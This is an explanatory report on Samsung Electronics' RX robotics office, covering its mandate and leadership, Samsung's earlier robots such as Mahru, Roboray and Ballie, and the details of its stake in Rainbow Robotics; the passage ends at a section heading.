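# Samsung Electronics' robotics division (RX): its origins, mandate, leadership and first humanoid robot

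## What the RX office is and where it sits in Samsung

The Robotics eXperience Business Promotion Office, or RX office, is the robotics unit of Samsung Electronics, the South Korean maker of memory chips, phones, televisions and home appliances. The English-language press mostly calls it Samsung's robotics division. Samsung announced the office on 21 July 2026. It brings the company's robot work into one organisation and reports directly to Roh Tae-moon, one of Samsung's two chief executives (Lee, 2026, *Samsung Electronics launches CEO-led robotics unit to drive future growth*). On 29 November 2026, Reuters reported that Samsung had shown its board a prototype humanoid robot and planned to unveil it in January at CES, the technology trade show in Las Vegas. AsiaOne's *Samsung Electronics gears up for debut of its first humanoid robot* (2026) reprints that report, which relies on one unnamed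 person for the plan. Samsung declined to comment.

### Two divisions, two chief executives

Samsung Electronics has two divisions (부문). Device Solutions, or DS, makes chips. Device eXperience, or DX, makes consumer products such as phones, televisions and washing machines. The DX name dates from a December 2021 reorganisation that put consumer electronics and mobile phones in a single division, according to Lee's *CE·IM Division Integrated Set Division Renamed 'DX (Device eXperience)'* in the newspaper Asia Economy.

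The heads of the two divisions are co-CEOs of the whole company. Samsung completed this arrangement in November 2025, when it named Roh, the head of DX, co-CEO alongside Jun Young-hyun, the head of DS (Samsung, 2025).

Each division contains businesses (사업부), which have their own product lines and heads. Those in DX include Mobile eXperience (MX), which makes Galaxy phones, and the network equipment, television and home appliance businesses. DS has Memory, System LSI (which designs processors and other logic chips) and Foundry (which manufactures chips to other companies' designs). Until 20 November 2026, each chief executive also ran one of these businesses. Jun then gave up Memory and Roh gave up MX, and the company said Roh would concentrate on "developing new growth engines, including robotics", according to Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electronics names new heads of memory, mobile businesses*.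 Roh remained head of the RX office, as 박 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 전영현·박학규·노태문 유임…사장 승진 3명 모두 반도체* for the Korean news site iNews24.

The two halves' profits are very unequal at the moment. Samsung Electronics made a record operating profit of 107.44 trillion won (about $80 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, and Nam put the chip side's share at 106.5 trillion, which leaves less than 1 trillion won for the rest of the company. When reporters in London asked Roh on 22 July why he had created the office, he began with the fields in which the DX Division was investing for future growth and described robotics as an important one, as 권 (2026) reported in *노태문 삼성전자 "로봇은 미래 성장동력"…대표 직속 조직으로 사업화 속도*. So the RX office sits on the less profitable DX side, but outside the phone, television and appliance businesses, and reports directly to the chief executive who runs that side.

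Samsung Electronics is also only one company in a much larger group, and headlines that say "Samsung" often blur the two. The group's other members, its affiliates, are separate companies with their own presidents. Financial News' *Samsung Electronics to Launch a Robot Organization Directly Under the CEO* (2026) names five that run factories or yards of their own:

- Samsung Display, which makes screens
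- Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which makes electronic components
- Samsung SDI, which makes batteries and has shown a prototype solid-state battery for humanoid robots
- Samsung Heavy Industries, which builds ships
- Samsung E&A, which builds industrial plants

It is unclear how far the RX office's authority extends into these companies. Financial News' *The Next Frontier Is Robots* (2026) expected it to act as a "control tower", a common Korean business term for a coordinating body, for the robot efforts of Electro-Mechanics, Display and SDI as well. On the same day, 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 노태문 대표 직속 'RX사업추진실' 신설…로봇 사업 속도*, used the term more narrowly to mean running the robot work that had been spread around Samsung Electronics itself.

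### What a "business promotion office" is

The office's Korean name is RX사업추진실, in which *saeop* (사업) means business, *chujin* (추진) means pushing something forward, and *sil* (실) means office. Its job is to get a business started, not to advertise one, so "Promotion" is a slightly misleading translation. Roh described the aim similarly in London, saying that Samsung had spent a long time on early-stage robot development and investment, and that he wanted to make a proper start on turning that work into a business.

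The main difference between the RX office and a *saeopbu* such as MX is that a *saeopbu* already has products and customers, and its performance shows up in the company's results. Nam gave a profit figure for chips but none for robots. The RX office has to write a strategy, develop technology and plan products.

The RX office's name doesn't show how senior it is, because Samsung uses the word *sil* (office) at several levels. *삼성전자 2027년 사장단 인사 명단* (정, 2026) lists the new head of the Memory Business as also heading the DRAM development *sil*, an office well inside one business of one division. The Business Support Office (사업지원실), which is led by a president and handles strategy, investment and management reviews for major businesses, is also a *sil*. The RX office reports to a chief executive, which is a better guide to its rank than its name.

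The word *sil* seems to mark a unit as permanent. The Business Support Office was a task force until 2025, and 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 사업지원실 격상 1년만에 4명 승진…전략·경영진단 인재 중용*, described its change to a *sil* as a promotion to a formal organisation. Samsung's previous central robot team, the Future Robotics Office, was a *chujindan* (추진단), a word that suggests a team assembled for a particular push. Judging by the names, the move from *chujindan* to *saeop-chujinsil* seems to be a similar step up.

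The RX office had not become a full business by early December 2026. Samsung reorganised the DX Division effective 1 December 2026, and the appliance business gained a home appliance team (사업팀) alongside its existing heating and cooling team. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 DX의 체질전환…M&A로 성장, 프리미엄폰으로 수익*, described the changes and mentioned none to the RX office.

"Division" is a loose translation and can mislead. In Samsung's own English, a Division is DX or DS, half of the company, so a reader who took the headlines literally would rank robotics with the entire chip operation. The word goes back at least to the day of the announcement, when Reuters used it in *Samsung Electronics creates robotics division; ex-Hyundai executive to head strategy* (Yang and Kim, 2026). The Investor, a Korean business site, wrote "business division", and TNW's *Samsung creates a CEO-led robotics division to chase humanoid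 robots* treated the creation of a separate division for robotics as the clearest signal in the news. By November Reuters had switched to "unit", which is less likely to mislead.

### Names and spellings

The office has no single English name. Lee shortened it to "RX Business Office", while Shaik (2026), in *Samsung creates a dedicated robotics division for future growth*, used "Samsung RX" alongside the full name. The older robot team adds to the confusion because its English name sometimes includes "office" too. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) calls it the "Future Robotics Office" in *Dr. Junho Oh elected as new President of KAR* (2026), while Asia Economy calls the same team a "task force" in *Oh Junho, Head of Samsung Future Robot Promotion Task Force*.

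The spelling of people's names varies too, because Koreans choose their own romanisation and newspapers often use a different one. Roh Tae-moon spells the surname 노 as "Roh", but a standard romanisation gives "No", as does a machine translation such as mt.co.kr's *'Snap, Click' Samsung Robot Unveiled..No Tae-moon Inspects It Personally* (2026).

| Name | Korean | Other English forms in print | Who or what |
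|---|---|---|---|
| RX office | RX사업추진실 | RX Business Promotion Office, RX Business Office, RX division, RX unit, Samsung RX | The robotics unit created in July 2026 |
| Future Robotics Office | 미래로봇추진단 | Future Robotics Task Force, Future Robot Promotion Task Force | The earlier robot team under the CEO |
| Roh Tae-moon | 노태문 | TM Roh, Roh Taemoon, No Tae-moon, No Taemun | Co-CEO, head of DX and of the RX office |
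| Jun Young-hyun | 전영현 | Young Hyun Jun, Jun Younghyun | Co-CEO, head of DS |
| Lee Dong-kun | 이동건 | Lee Dongkun, Lee Dong-gun, Lee Dong-geon | Head of the RX office's strategy team |
| Kim Hyoun-jin | 김현진 | Kim Hyun-jin | Robot control researcher recruited to the RX office |
| Kim Ui-kyum | 김의겸 | Kim Eui-gyeom | Robot hand researcher recruited to the RX office |
| Oh Jun-ho | 오준호 | Junho Oh, Oh Junho | Head of the Future Robotics Office |

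### The robotics terms, with one factory job

Samsung (2026) describes its factories as a chain from incoming materials through production and inspection to final shipment. For one small job in the middle of that chain, a worker at a bench picks a circuit board out of a tray, turns it the right way round and presses it into the frame of a phone.

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, with a torso, two arms and usually hands and legs. It is appealing because it could in principle stand at the same bench and use the same tray as a human worker. A conventional factory robot is more often a single arm bolted to the floor, with the workstation built around it.

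Manipulation here means picking up the board, turning it and putting it in place. Once it has gripped the board, the robot has to shift it in its hand until it faces the right way, without dropping or cracking it. According to The Investor, Samsung considers the dexterous hand one of the hardest and most expensive parts of a humanoid, at 17 to 31 per cent of component costs.

The robot also has to work nearly every time. Kris Hauser, who heads the robotics lab in the RX office, said in September that a factory owner would laugh at a robot with a 99 per cent success rate, because a production line needs 99.99 per cent. A robot that fits one board every ten seconds would fail about every 17 minutes at 99 per cent, and about every 28 hours at 99.99 per cent.

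An actuator is the motor unit, often with gears and sensors built in, that drives a joint. A humanoid needs at least one for each joint in its shoulders, elbows, wrists and legs, and its fingers need their own drives. 박 (2026) reported in *삼성전자 DX 인사 키워드는 '체질전환'…로봇·AI 인재 전진 배치* that the head of the RX office's Robotics System Group was promoted in November 2026 for work on robot drive units and their control.

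The actuators are controlled by physical AI, the industry's term for AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. In the phone example, the software has to find the board in a camera image, decide how to grip it and correct the grip if the board slips. The RX office's Physical AI Lab works on walking, whole-body control (keeping the robot balanced while its arms move) and reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error.

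A robot foundation model is one way to build that software. Engineers train one large neural network on data from many robots and tasks, then adapt it to each new job with much less data, instead of writing or training separate programs for the circuit board, the battery and the screws. This may not get a robot to 99.99 per cent on a real line. Financial News expected Samsung to look for acquisitions and investments in several areas, including these models.

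### How to read the reporting

Almost all public information about the RX office comes from Samsung, Korean reporters with unnamed contacts, or the Reuters story of 29 November, and these sources are not equally reliable.

Samsung's announcement of 21 July is good evidence of what the company decided and intends, but weaker evidence that any of it will happen on time. The number of articles adds little to this evidence. *삼성전자, 대표 직속 '로봇 사업 조직' 신설* (김, 2026) and *삼성전자, '대표 직속' 로봇 조직 띄운다…로보틱스 사업 추진 본격화* (임, 2026) appeared in different newspapers but contain almost the same sentence about making robots a core pillar of future growth, probably taken from the press release. Statements by named people, such as Roh in London or Hauser in September, also give the company's side, but readers at least know who is answerable for them.

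Korean business reporting uses stock phrases whose meaning is easily lost in translation. *Eopgye-e ttareumyeon* (업계에 따르면), "according to the industry", can refer to a Samsung employee, a supplier or an analyst, and the reader can't tell which. *Allyeojyeotda* (알려졌다), "it is known that", is even vaguer. *Puridoenda* (풀이된다), "this can be read as", introduces the reporter's own interpretation. One article can mix these with firm facts. In the report by 박 on the November promotions, the names and job titles come from Samsung's announcement, while the plan to show a humanoid at CES is only "known". That article appeared on 24 November, five days before the Reuters story, so the plan was already being reported, but both stories could rely on the same people.

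Reuters was more open about its limited sourcing. It attributed the plan to one person familiar with the matter, who it said wanted anonymity because Samsung had yet to unveil the prototype. Reuters is a careful agency, so the report is probably right about the main point, but details such as what the robot did in front of the board depend on that one person's account.

Much of that caution disappeared as the story spread. TechSpot's *Samsung to showcase its first humanoid robot at CES in January* (2026) relied on the same unnamed person, and Mehta's *Samsung's first humanoid robot could get a (literal) hand* (2026) relied on a Korea Times report. On 30 November, 강's *삼성 휴머노이드 CES서 베일 벗는다* (2026) stated without qualification that Samsung would show its own humanoid for the first time at CES. The Korea Herald's *Samsung, LG to showcase humanoid robots at CES 2027 with different focus* (2026),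 a Yonhap news agency story dated 4 December, stayed closer to the evidence, saying that Samsung and its rival LG were "expected" to unveil their robots there.

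## Samsung's own robots before 2026: research humanoids, home robots and walking aids

Samsung Electronics built a walking humanoid robot in 2007 and showed another in 2012, so the humanoid planned for CES 2027 isn't its first. Both were research robots and were not for sale. Most of the home robots Samsung designed later didn't go on sale either; the exception is its robot vacuum cleaners.

### Mahru, 2004 to 2009

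Samsung began developing humanoids in 2004 with the Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST), a government research institute in Seoul, according to New Atlas' *Samsung's new Roboray humanoid robot walks the walk* (2012). They built several versions of a humanoid named Mahru. KIST is a different institution from KAIST, the university whose researchers founded Rainbow Robotics.

The original Mahru was partly an attempt to make a household robot cheap. In *Network-based Humanoid 'MAHRU' as Ubiquitous Robotic Companion*, You, Kim and colleagues at KIST considered it almost impossible to bring the price down while packing control, recognition, reasoning and services into the robot's body. They left the body with little more than the electronics it needed to move, and did the rest on outside computers over a wireless network. An owner would buy a fairly cheap robot, sign up for a communications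 service and add new abilities later, much as people then bought extras for their mobile phones.

The KIST robot was 150 cm tall, weighed 67 kg and had 35 degrees of freedom (independent joint movements). A controller inside it adjusted the whole body 400 times a second. The robot sent camera images, sound and force readings wirelessly to six PCs, which did the slower work of recognition and decision-making about 12 times a second. Keeping movement control on board makes sense because a robot that is starting to fall can't wait for a reply over a network. With the PCs' help, Mahru could recognise faces, gestures, solid objects and 100 spoken words.

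To walk, Mahru had to control its zero moment point, the point on the floor where the tipping effects of gravity and of the robot's own motion cancel out. As long as that point stays under the sole of a planted foot, the robot doesn't tip over. The controller therefore moved the point from one sole to the other while both feet were on the ground, then held it under the standing foot while the other leg swung forward. To simplify the calculation, the controller treated the whole robot as a single weight at its centre of mass. If Mahru stretched its arms out in front, its weight shifted forward and the legs had to compensate. It walked on level floors at up to 0.9 km/h.

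The second version, Mahru II, performed the Korean folk dance Arirang during the 2005 APEC meetings in Busan. The researchers had recorded about 70 seconds of a human dancer wearing 41 markers, and their software fitted the arm movements to the robot, which had only five joints in each arm. The dancer also took several steps, but the robot skipped these and used its legs to keep its balance.

Samsung's own version followed in 2007. *Biped humanoid robot Mahru III* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2007) describes a robot of the same height that weighed 62 kg and walked at 1.3 km/h, about a quarter of a normal human pace. It could cope with bumps 1 cm high, which matters in homes with door sills and rug edges. The team worked at a Samsung manufacturing technology centre in Suwon and presented Mahru III as a pilot platform for future household companions. Like KIST's robot, it had electronics designed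 for later use over a network.

Sources disagree about who developed Mahru III. Kwon and colleagues wrote that Samsung had developed it and, at least in their summary, didn't mention KIST. But KIST showed the robot at an open house in December 2009, where it copied the movements of a person in a sensor suit, and The Robot Report's *Real-Life Avatar Robot* (2009) called it a joint development. The shared name and the partnership since 2004 also suggest joint development. Mahru III was probably a Samsung design within a joint programme.

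### Roboray, 2012

Samsung presented its next humanoid, Roboray, in October 2012 at IROS, a large robotics research conference held that year in Portugal. The researchers belonged to the Samsung Advanced Institute of Technology, the company's long-term research laboratory, although New Atlas credited the robot to "Samsung's robotics division", the label the press gave the RX office nearly fourteen years later. Kyungsik Roh, one of the engineers behind Mahru III, led the team. He is a different person from the present co-CEO.

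Roboray was the same height and weight as Mahru III, with 32 joints not counting its fingers. The big change was in the legs. In a conventional humanoid of the time, the computer set an angle for each joint and the motor held it stiffly. That works on a floor known in advance, but a stiff leg that lands on an unexpected bump passes the shock straight to the body. Roboray controlled torque, the turning force at each joint, which let the leg give way a little and then recover.

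*Development of the lower limbs for a humanoid robot* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2012) explains how the team built this. The lower body had 13 powered joints, all with torque sensors except the waist. Tendons drove the joints that swing the leg forwards and backwards, making them springy and "back-drivable", meaning that a push on the leg could turn the motor. Small controller boards spread around the robot ran the joints. The team tested the legs by having them walk forward.

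The difference showed in the robot's walk. Mahru III kept its knees bent, as humanoids commonly had for a decade. In a video that New Atlas described, Roboray walked down a slope with straight legs and adjusted when a researcher pushed it. New Atlas reported that the springy joints also saved energy. But Roboray was a research project with no sale in prospect. It hadn't yet run, as humanoids from Honda, Toyota and KAIST had, and Samsung's team was still writing its face and speech recognition software.

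KAIST's work has a later connection with Samsung. Oh Jun-ho, who developed its humanoid HUBO, went on to head Samsung's Future Robotics Office.

### The claim that the 2027 robot is Samsung's "first"

AsiaOne ran the Reuters story of 29 November 2026 under a headline about Samsung's "first humanoid robot", but the story itself refers only to Samsung's humanoid prototype and its planned debut and never uses the word "first".

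The headline is wrong if taken literally, because Mahru III had two legs, and Samsung's engineers called it a humanoid and said their company had developed it. KIST's part in the project arguably makes it less than fully Samsung's own. That argument is weaker for Roboray, because the paper New Atlas drew on was written entirely by Samsung researchers, although New Atlas did place the robot within the longer collaboration with KIST.

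Narrower versions of the claim are easier to defend. The 2027 machine would be the first humanoid from the RX office, and probably the first Samsung has built with a definite plan to put it to work. It may also be the first Samsung has shown at CES, since Roboray debuted at an academic conference. Mahru III and Roboray were mainly experiments in walking, but Reuters' unnamed source said Samsung was now concentrating on what the hands can do.

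### Robot vacuum cleaners

KIST's researchers cited robot vacuum cleaners as evidence that people would buy robots. You and colleagues noted that the American company iRobot had sold a million of them in two years. Samsung entered the same business, and by 2012 New Atlas listed robot vacuums among Samsung's commercial products.

The Bespoke AI Jet Bot Steam Ultra, which Samsung showed at CES in January 2026, is far more advanced than the line's early models, but its job is still narrow. Samsung (2026) said that its 3D sensor could recognise spilled liquids, even transparent ones such as water. The sensor uses active stereo, which generally means projecting a pattern of light and comparing two views of it to judge distance. The robot's camera helps it navigate and also lets it monitor the home, sending alerts about pets or suspicious activity while the owner is out. Owners can give it orders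 in ordinary speech through Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant.

According to the small print, a spill must measure at least 7 cm by 7 cm, or about 15 ml, to count as one. The pet function recognises only cats and dogs, and may fail to recognise an animal lying in an awkward position. Samsung also warned that too much liquid could cause the robot to spread the mess.

These limits are tolerable in a vacuum cleaner, which moves over a flat floor, doesn't have to pick anything up, and can clean a missed patch the next day. A robot that drops a plate can't undo the mistake. This probably explains much of why Samsung could sell vacuum cleaners for so long while its more ambitious home robots stayed at trade shows.

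### The Samsung Bots and the GEMS walking aid

Between 2019 and 2022 Samsung showed several prototypes at CES under the name Samsung Bot. Bot Care was a companion meant to check an older person's health at home. Bot Chef was a helper for the kitchen counter, and Bot Handy was a wheeled, one-armed robot meant for chores such as clearing away dishes. None of them was sold in shops.

GEMS, short for Gait Enhancing and Motivating System, was an exoskeleton (a powered, wearable frame) that fitted around the hips. Shaik said it was intended for people, such as the elderly, who have difficulty walking, running or even standing up.

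The hard part of such a device is timing. A gait cycle, from one heel strike to the next by the same foot, takes roughly a second at a comfortable pace. In that time the thigh swings forward and then back. A motor at the hip can help with both movements, but only if it pushes in the direction the thigh is moving. A push that comes a quarter of a second late, or about a quarter of a cycle, will work against the wearer for part of the step.

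A hip device therefore usually has to anticipate the wearer's movement. Its sensors measure the angle of each hip many times a second. The controller compares the latest readings with the rhythm of the last few steps to estimate how far through the cycle each leg is, then sets the motor's force to match. If the wearer speeds up, the controller has to correct its estimate within a step or two. A sudden stop is harder to handle, because the estimate is based on a rhythm that no longer applies. The controller has to detect the stop and cut the force quickly, since the people most likely to need the help are also those an unexpected push could most easily unbalance.

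Samsung showed GEMS at CES 2020 and planned to launch it in 2022. Shaik wrote in July 2026 that it had never launched, and suggested that Samsung might now move the work to the RX office. Samsung did not put GEMS on general sale in 2022 as planned, but it continued the idea under a new name, Bot Fit, and took that device to business customers in South Korea first.

### Ballie

Samsung made more public promises about Ballie than about any of its other robots. Ballie first appeared at CES on 6 January 2020 as a small yellow ball that rolled around the house and responded to its owner rather like a pet dog. Dezeen's *Ballie the rolling robot is Samsung's near-future vision of personal care* (2020) listed a camera, voice activation and on-device AI, with uses ranging from waking people up to acting as a fitness assistant. Ballie was then a prototype that Samsung had no plan to sell, according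 to TechRadar's *Samsung’s Ballie robot is delayed again* (2025).

Samsung brought Ballie back at CES 2024 with a projector and a larger body, almost the size of a basketball. It still ran on wheels, so it could cover only one floor of a house. TechRadar listed a 4K camera at the front, a 2K camera at the back, microphones, speakers and a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected light. Unlike a smart speaker, Ballie could roll up to a person and project a picture onto the nearest surface. The design won a gold award from iF Design, whose listing gives Ballie's launch date as 2025.

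Samsung had earlier said at CES 2024 that Ballie would arrive that year, according to Tom's Guide's *Samsung's Ballie robot is finally coming later this summer* (2025), but the robot didn't launch in 2024. At CES 2025 Samsung promised a launch in the first half of that year and ran a looped demonstration of the projector and AI features, but TechRadar noted that visitors couldn't really interact with the robot.

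On 9 April 2025, Samsung (2025) gave a more specific and slightly later release plan, announcing that Ballie would be available to consumers in the United States and South Korea "this Summer" with Google's Gemini AI model. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung AI Robot 'Bolly' Equipped with Google Gemini* (2025) predicted a release as early as May or June.

Gemini was meant to let Ballie hold a conversation about what it saw, rather than just follow commands. In Samsung's example, an owner getting dressed for work asks Ballie how they look. Gemini and Samsung's own language models interpret the question together with the camera image, and Ballie suggests a brighter shirt or a different accessory. If the owner says they feel tired, Gemini can draw on Google Search for advice about exercise or sleep. Because Gemini ran on Google Cloud, some of this processing would happen outside the robot. KIST had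 tried to split the processing in much the same way with Mahru and its six PCs.

Samsung opened a sign-up page for people interested in buying Ballie, but it never announced a price, and summer passed without a launch. Ballie was also missing from IFA, the Berlin consumer electronics show in September (SamMobile, 2025). In December a Samsung spokesperson told TechRadar, "We are continuing to refine and perfect the technology". The spokesperson gave no new release date, but it sounded as if Samsung still planned to release the robot.

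A month later, Samsung left Ballie out of CES 2026. Its long press release for the show covered refrigerators, televisions and the new robot vacuum, but didn't mention Ballie. When the news agency Bloomberg asked about the robot, Samsung called it an "active innovation platform" within the company, SamMobile (2026) reported on 8 January. Samsung added that, after several years of practical testing, Ballie was still useful for developing other things, such as smart home features and privacy protections.

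Many headlines went further and said that Samsung had shelved Ballie indefinitely. heise's *Samsung indefinitely shelves robot Ballie* attributed that phrase to Bloomberg, which cited an email from a Samsung spokesperson. It is less clear that Samsung itself used those words. ChannelNews' *CES 2026* (2026) noted that the company had not said whether Ballie was cancelled or still coming. Android Authority's *Samsung’s Ballie robot rolls to a halt* (2026) reported that the sign-up page was still online in January. Nothing had changed by March, when SamMobile (2026) complained that Samsung had avoided the question of a release. In practice, Ballie has become an internal research project.

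### Shown, promised and sold

| Robot | When Samsung showed it | Launch date Samsung gave | On sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahru III | 2007, at a research conference | None | No, research only |
| Roboray | 2012, at a research conference | None | No, research only |
| Robot vacuum cleaners | Many models, including one at CES 2026 | Regular product launches | Yes, since 2012 or earlier |
| Bot Care, Bot Chef, Bot Handy | CES, 2019 to 2022 | No firm date | No |
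| GEMS | CES 2020 | 2022 | Not under that name; its successor, Bot Fit, went to businesses first |
| Ballie | CES 2020, 2024 and 2025 | 2024, then the first half of 2025, then summer 2025 | No |

Samsung missed all four dates in the table for GEMS and Ballie. Shaik gave no reason for GEMS, but there are two competing explanations for Ballie.

Samsung said in December 2025 that Ballie's technology needed more work. That summer, people in the industry had told the Korea Times that Samsung couldn't decide what Ballie was for in a home already full of AI devices, and market watchers expected a price above $2,000, according to the summary in heise's *Samsung's AI ball robot Ballie will probably be delayed* (2025). A Galaxy phone could do most of what Ballie did. One of the unnamed industry sources thought the robot might be "technically mature" and that Samsung was still gauging how buyers would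 react to the price. SamMobile also mentioned an earlier report that Ballie had been ready for months but Samsung had never been convinced that it should release the robot.

The commercial explanation is more convincing, though its sources are anonymous. It accounts for why Samsung stopped talking about Ballie as a product instead of setting a fourth date. Android Authority reached a similar view without inside sources, arguing that voice assistants were already in speakers, phones, televisions and watches, so a robot on wheels had to do more than they could, and do it reliably. The technical explanation can't be ruled out, because a company that is confident in its robot usually lets visitors try it, and Samsung didn't at CES 2025.

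Samsung's 2026 plan to put robots in its own factories before selling them for homes avoids part of this problem. A factory robot doesn't compete with a phone, and Samsung can judge whether it is worth what it costs to build. But it has to be far more reliable than any home robot Samsung has shown.

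## The purchase of Rainbow Robotics and stakes in other robot companies, 2023 to 2026

Most of Samsung's home robots never went on sale, but in 2023 the company began buying shares in Rainbow Robotics, a robot maker that already had customers. By March 2025 Samsung Electronics had spent about 354 billion won on the shares, which gave it 35 per cent of the company and the right to choose the whole board. It has also invested much smaller sums in foreign robot start-ups, including 1X Technologies and Skild AI.

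### Two share purchases and an option

Samsung first invested in Rainbow Robotics on 2 January 2023, when it bought newly issued shares from the company. In March it bought more from existing shareholders, outside the stock exchange. *최대주주 변경 Comment* (이, 2025), a note for the Korean brokerage Meritz, lists the number of shares and the amount paid in each purchase.

| Date | What Samsung did | Shares | Paid (won) | Price per share (won) | Stake afterwards |
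|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2023 | Bought newly issued shares | 1,940,200 | 59.0 billion | about 30,400 | 10.2% |
| 15 March 2023 | Bought existing shares | 913,936 | 27.8 billion | about 30,400 | 14.7% |
| 31 December 2024 | Exercised part of its option | 3,935,814 | 267.5 billion | about 68,000 | 35.0% |
| Total | | 6,789,950 | 354.3 billion | about 52,200 | 35.0% |

The call option in the last step dates from the March 2023 deal. It gave Samsung the right, but not the obligation, to buy shares later on agreed terms. It covered all 8,550,439 shares then held by Rainbow's largest shareholder and people connected with him, about 44 per cent of the company. Samsung had until 14 March 2029 to use it.

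Samsung completed its takeover of Rainbow on 12 March 2025, according to Samsung Electronics' *Interim Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025), about three weeks after the payment date in the Meritz note. The takeover is often dated to 2024, when Samsung's board decided on it. Samsung's own announcement, reprinted as *Samsung Electronics To Become Largest Shareholder in Rainbow Robotics* (2025), put the March 2023 stake at 14.7 per cent, which also fits the share count, but KED Global's *Samsung joins humanoid robots race with larger stake in Rainbow Robotics* (2024) gave 14.99 per cent.

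The first 59 billion won Samsung paid went to Rainbow in exchange for new shares, and the rest went to existing shareholders. This doesn't seem to have left Rainbow short of money, since Rainbow had about 91 billion won in cash and short-term financial assets when Samsung took control.

Oh Jun-ho, HUBO's developer, had been Rainbow's largest shareholder. The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics accelerates robotics business* (2024) reported that his stake fell from 17.37 to 7.78 per cent. This drop of 9.59 percentage points is a little under half of the 20.3 points Samsung gained, so other holders covered by the option must have sold the rest. Oh retired from Rainbow to take up his post at Samsung but remained Rainbow's second-largest shareholder.

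### What the option was worth

KED Global described the option differently, as a right to buy first if the holders put their shares up for sale. That would be a right of first refusal, which the buyer can use only if the holders decide to sell, normally by matching an outside offer. With a call option, the buyer decides whether to buy and pays the agreed price, however high the market price has risen.

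The price Samsung paid suggests that it held a true call option, because a buyer matching an outside offer would not have paid so far below the shares' value. On 12 March 2025, the day the deal closed, Samsung Electronics valued the 2.85 million Rainbow shares it already owned at 900.5 billion won, or 315,500 won each. The option let it buy another 3.94 million at about 68,000 won each. Samsung therefore saved around 247,500 won a share, or 974 billion won in total, which it recorded in its accounts as the option's value.

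The exercise price was still more than double what Samsung had paid in 2023, so the agreement probably contained a formula that raised it over time or by some other measure. The founders gave up a great deal by agreeing to it. They may have thought the terms fair in March 2023, when Samsung was paying 30,400 won a share and its investment was likely to push the share price up.

Samsung's accounts put the total "consideration" for Rainbow at 2.14 trillion won, about six times the cash it had actually spent. Accounting rules caused the gap. When a company gains control of a business in stages, it has to value everything it gives up or already holds at the market price of the day. The total therefore has three parts:

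- 267.5 billion won in cash
- 974.3 billion won for the option it used up
- 900.5 billion won for the shares it already owned

Samsung also recorded gains from the revaluation in the first quarter of 2025: 847.7 billion won on its older shares and 600.6 billion won on the option. Together these gains were about four times the total it had invested in Rainbow, but they brought in no cash and did not count towards operating profit.

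Samsung can still buy 4,581,865 shares under the option, according to the Meritz note, which would raise its stake to 58.6 per cent. If the exercise price is still near 68,000 won, the shares would cost about 311 billion won. At the share price of late November 2026, they were worth around 2.3 trillion won. Samsung has until March 2029 to decide, so it can wait to see whether Rainbow's robots sell before it pays for a majority.

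### How a 35 per cent holder gets a subsidiary

Under the international accounting rules that South Korea follows, a company is a subsidiary if its parent controls it, whether or not the parent owns more than half the shares. The parent has control if it can direct the decisions that matter most in the business and gains or loses by the results. Control usually comes from holding a majority of the votes, but it can also come from an agreement between shareholders.

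Samsung Electronics justified consolidating Rainbow by citing its right to appoint the entire board. Thirty-five per cent of the votes wouldn't guarantee that right, so it presumably comes from an agreement with the founders. Accounting rules also allow a company to count votes it could acquire through an option, if using the option would be practical and worthwhile. Samsung might have been able to argue that too, since its option could raise its stake to 58.6 per cent, but it relied on its right to appoint the board.

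Until March 2025 Samsung treated Rainbow as an associate and recorded only its own share of Rainbow's profit or loss, in a single line. It now includes all of Rainbow's sales, costs, assets and debts in its accounts, then separates out the 65 per cent that belongs to other shareholders. If Rainbow makes an operating loss of 5.4 billion won, Samsung's consolidated operating profit falls by the full amount. Before tax and financial items, the other shareholders' share of that loss is about 3.5 billion won.

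When Samsung consolidated Rainbow, it also had to value the company's assets. It recorded 366.6 billion won of identifiable assets, including 231.2 billion of intangibles, a category that includes technology and customer relationships, and 20.7 billion of buildings and equipment. After debts, the identifiable assets were worth 313.9 billion won. Samsung recorded a further 2.03 trillion won as goodwill, the part of a purchase price above the value of identifiable net assets. Nearly all of Rainbow's value in Samsung's accounts therefore reflects expectations of future business, measured at a stock market price ten times what Samsung had paid two years earlier.

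Samsung controls Rainbow through its board, but outside investors are entitled to most of the company's profits. At the end of 2024, market watchers speculated about a merger, according to The Korea Times, but Samsung spoke only of synergy between the two companies. Rainbow was still separately listed in late November 2026.

### Hubo's descendants

Oh's team at KAIST founded Rainbow in 2011, after building HUBO, which the Korean press regularly calls the country's first humanoid to walk on two legs. Rainbow listed on KOSDAQ, South Korea's smaller, technology-heavy stock market, in February 2021 and opened a sales company in Illinois in April 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Strengthens Robot Business Fully... Becomes Largest Shareholder of Rainbow Robotics*. Its customers included Google, the Korean defence company LIG Nex1, the US Naval Research Laboratory and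 the US National Science Foundation.

Those are mostly research and defence customers, and a laboratory that buys a walking robot to study doesn't need it to be 99.99 per cent reliable. Rainbow's more ordinary industrial product is the collaborative robot, or cobot, a jointed arm that can work near people. Manufacturers usually put conventional factory arms behind a fence because they are strong and fast. A cobot is generally lighter and slower, and it stops when it senses an unexpected force, such as contact with a person, so a manufacturer can set one up at an existing bench without rebuilding the area around it.

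In 2024 Rainbow announced the RB-Y1, a robot with a two-armed upper body on a wheeled base. The Robot Report's *Samsung increases stake in Rainbow Robotics, establishes Future Robotics Office* (2024) described it as a dual-armed mobile manipulator. Korean reporters call this type a "mobile humanoid" or "semi-humanoid", though whether it counts as a humanoid is partly subjective.

Wheels may be better than legs for the phone assembly job described earlier. The floor of a phone factory is flat, and a wheeled base can't easily fall over and can carry a heavy battery without balancing it. The robot does need two arms, one to hold the frame and the other to press in the circuit board. Legs would help on stairs or on the uneven ground of a shipyard.

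Rainbow also makes four-legged robots and autonomous mobile robots, which carry goods around a factory or warehouse on wheels. KED Global reported that when Samsung exercised its option, Rainbow was developing several such robots with Hyundai Rotem. The partnership was slightly awkward because Rotem belongs to Hyundai Motor Group, which owns the American robot maker Boston Dynamics and is one of Samsung's main Korean rivals in humanoids.

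Samsung exhibited a four-legged robot from Rainbow, its new subsidiary, at its annual shareholders' meeting on 19 March 2025, one week after the deal closed. A photograph in The Investor shows the robot handing a visitor a bottle of water.

### Rising sales, continuing losses

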